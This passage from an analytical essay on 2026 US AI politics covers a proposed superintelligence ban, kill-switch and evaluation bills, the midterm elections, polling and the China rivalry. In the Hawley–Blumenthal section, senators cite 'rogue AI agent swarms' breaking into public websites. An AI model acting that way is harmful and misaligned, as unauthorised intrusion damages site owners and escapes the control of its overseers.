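The industry is not politically weak. Alphabet alone was raising more than a thousand times what all the AI super PACs spent. Companies would have reason to spend far more to fight a law against their most valuable future products than to fight another set of safety rules.

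### Opposition in both parties

Some of Trump's allies want AI slowed. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a conditional ban. *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed* (Inskeep, 2026) is an NPR interview with him from a few days after the company leaders' call. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that both men consider unchecked AI dangerous and Washington too slow to rein it in.

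Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have worked together on a bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September they pressed Senate leaders for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their warning that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

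Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said on September 13 that Congress should act "so that we can slow down" the pace of development. According to Superville and Tang, he gave no concrete steps. The week before, former President Obama had advised the party to campaign on AI, with plans to address safety, children and lost jobs.

The Democrats who want limits also want to keep advanced chips from China. In June Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia on its compliance with export controls, after prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists export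 control legislation among the subjects of his statement. A Democratic government might therefore slow American AI but protect its lead by tightening the chip controls.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Only one of the main proposals from September 2026 would set a permanent ceiling.

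| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Permanent ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new agency has rules | Yes, for superintelligence |
| Federal evaluation programme | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Assess and monitor AI systems | No |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Regulate frontier companies, building on their June draft | No |
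| House "kill switch" bill | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a way for people to shut AI systems down | No |

The Sanders–Casar bill would "permanently prohibit" superintelligence, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty", and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

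The summary's definition covers less capable systems than the bill's name implies. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Since the best models already equal or beat people at many intellectual tasks, a court might decide that the ban covered systems on sale today. Narrower wording would probably win more votes, but it would let companies get closer to the danger.

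The bill would use export controls as well as international agreements to pursue a worldwide ban. So even the strictest proposal in Congress would keep one of the primacy doctrine's main instruments, but for the opposite purpose.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future", a more modest claim than "permanently". Some safety advocates were more reserved. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call, and had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, likewise asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety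 standards". American limits under such a deal would depend on China accepting them too.

None of the bills was close to passing. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that senators expected no movement on the Sanders and Hawley bills or on one from Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition. The House then left for a six-week recess.

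### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on January 3, 2027. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over AI data centres with helping to shape key races. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

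White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races where crypto or AI groups had spent money and a result was known by the next morning. Their side lost nine. But more than $64 million of the spending was crypto money in one Ohio race, so the total is a poor measure of what voters think about AI. Republicans also lost widely that night, including many whom the safety-minded Public First had supported. In Alabama, for example, Public First spent $960,000 in the primary on a Republican who went on to lose.

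The votes on data centres are better evidence because people were voting directly on AI infrastructure, but their complaints are mostly about electricity bills, water and farmland. Someone can oppose a nearby data centre without having an opinion on superintelligence, and might change their mind if a company solved the electricity problem. Local refusals could still slow American AI by limiting computing power, which might make a ceiling more attractive to officials who feared falling behind.

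The new Democratic majority plans to legislate on AI. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes proposals aimed at both AI systems and data centres, a sharp shift from a Republican Congress that mostly promoted AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party thinks AI's rapid growth requires action. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Until 2029, a serious limit on AI would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

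### What the polls asked

Americans are plainly worried about AI. It is less clear that they want a permanent ceiling, because pollsters have mostly asked about something else.

- **Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025.** Of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This combines supporters of a pause with supporters of a permanent ban.
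- **CBS News, September 2026.** Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, as the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) puts it. The result concerns AI in general, so it favours something like a pause over a complete halt, but a person could want AI to continue and still want superintelligence banned.
- **Quinnipiac University, September 30, 2026.** In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These findings are about fear and supervision. Neither a pause nor a ban follows from them.
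- **AP-NORC, October 2026.** Asked about the speed of AI development, 64% of US adults answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. This is a question about pace, with no limit attached.

The AP-NORC poll also asked what the government should treat as important. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A politician who put safety ahead of the race would evidently have plenty of support.

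That support might shrink under pressure. People can rate each aim separately in a survey without saying how much of one they would give up for another. None of these results shows how many would still want a ban if China were known to be breaking it. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill observed that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. That fear is at least as consistent with Vance's view that a dangerous technology belongs in the right hands as it is with the case for a ceiling.

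### A new president, or the same rivalry?

One conclusion is that the doctrine is the main barrier and that an election could remove it, because American policy depends heavily on one president who thinks the danger is a hoax. Trump set out the doctrine in executive orders that his successor can cancel. Most voters don't rank competition with China among their top concerns, opponents of the doctrine include both Bannon and Sanders, and the industry's political spending achieved little in 2026. The United States was also taking part in international safety work as recently as 2024.

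The other conclusion is that the doctrine only expresses a rivalry that any president would face. Sullivan provides the best evidence for it, since he served the administration that Trump attacks for overregulating AI. He said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he had regarded competition with China as "a defining feature of modern geopolitics" from the beginning. After leaving office, he wrote in Foreign Affairs about what Washington needs "to prevail" in a technological rivalry that includes AI. Sullivan has a policy record to defend, but Khanna's demand for inspections and Jeffries's interest in export controls also support this conclusion.

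Both conclusions understate the difference between rivalry and primacy. On The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, Sullivan summed up Biden's later China policy as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition". He thought this approach could survive even very powerful AI. A president who manages rivalry this way will want China to accept the same limits and will want proof that it has. These are conditions for accepting a ceiling, like those the United States set in its missile treaties with Moscow. Only a president committed to primacy will also object that a ceiling would let China become an equal.

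The estimate of danger is also a separate question. A successor could give up primacy and still think loss of control was far-fetched, and so have little reason to limit AI. It could also want to stay ahead but fear a catastrophe enough to prefer a reliable limit on AI to an immediate race.

Dropping the doctrine would remove an obstacle, but it would help a pause more than a permanent ceiling. A new president could accept parity with China, rejoin international safety work and begin talks on verification within weeks. Investors would still prefer a delay to a ban, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that most politicians who want AI slowed would too. A treaty imposing a permanent ceiling would also need the votes of two thirds of the senators present.
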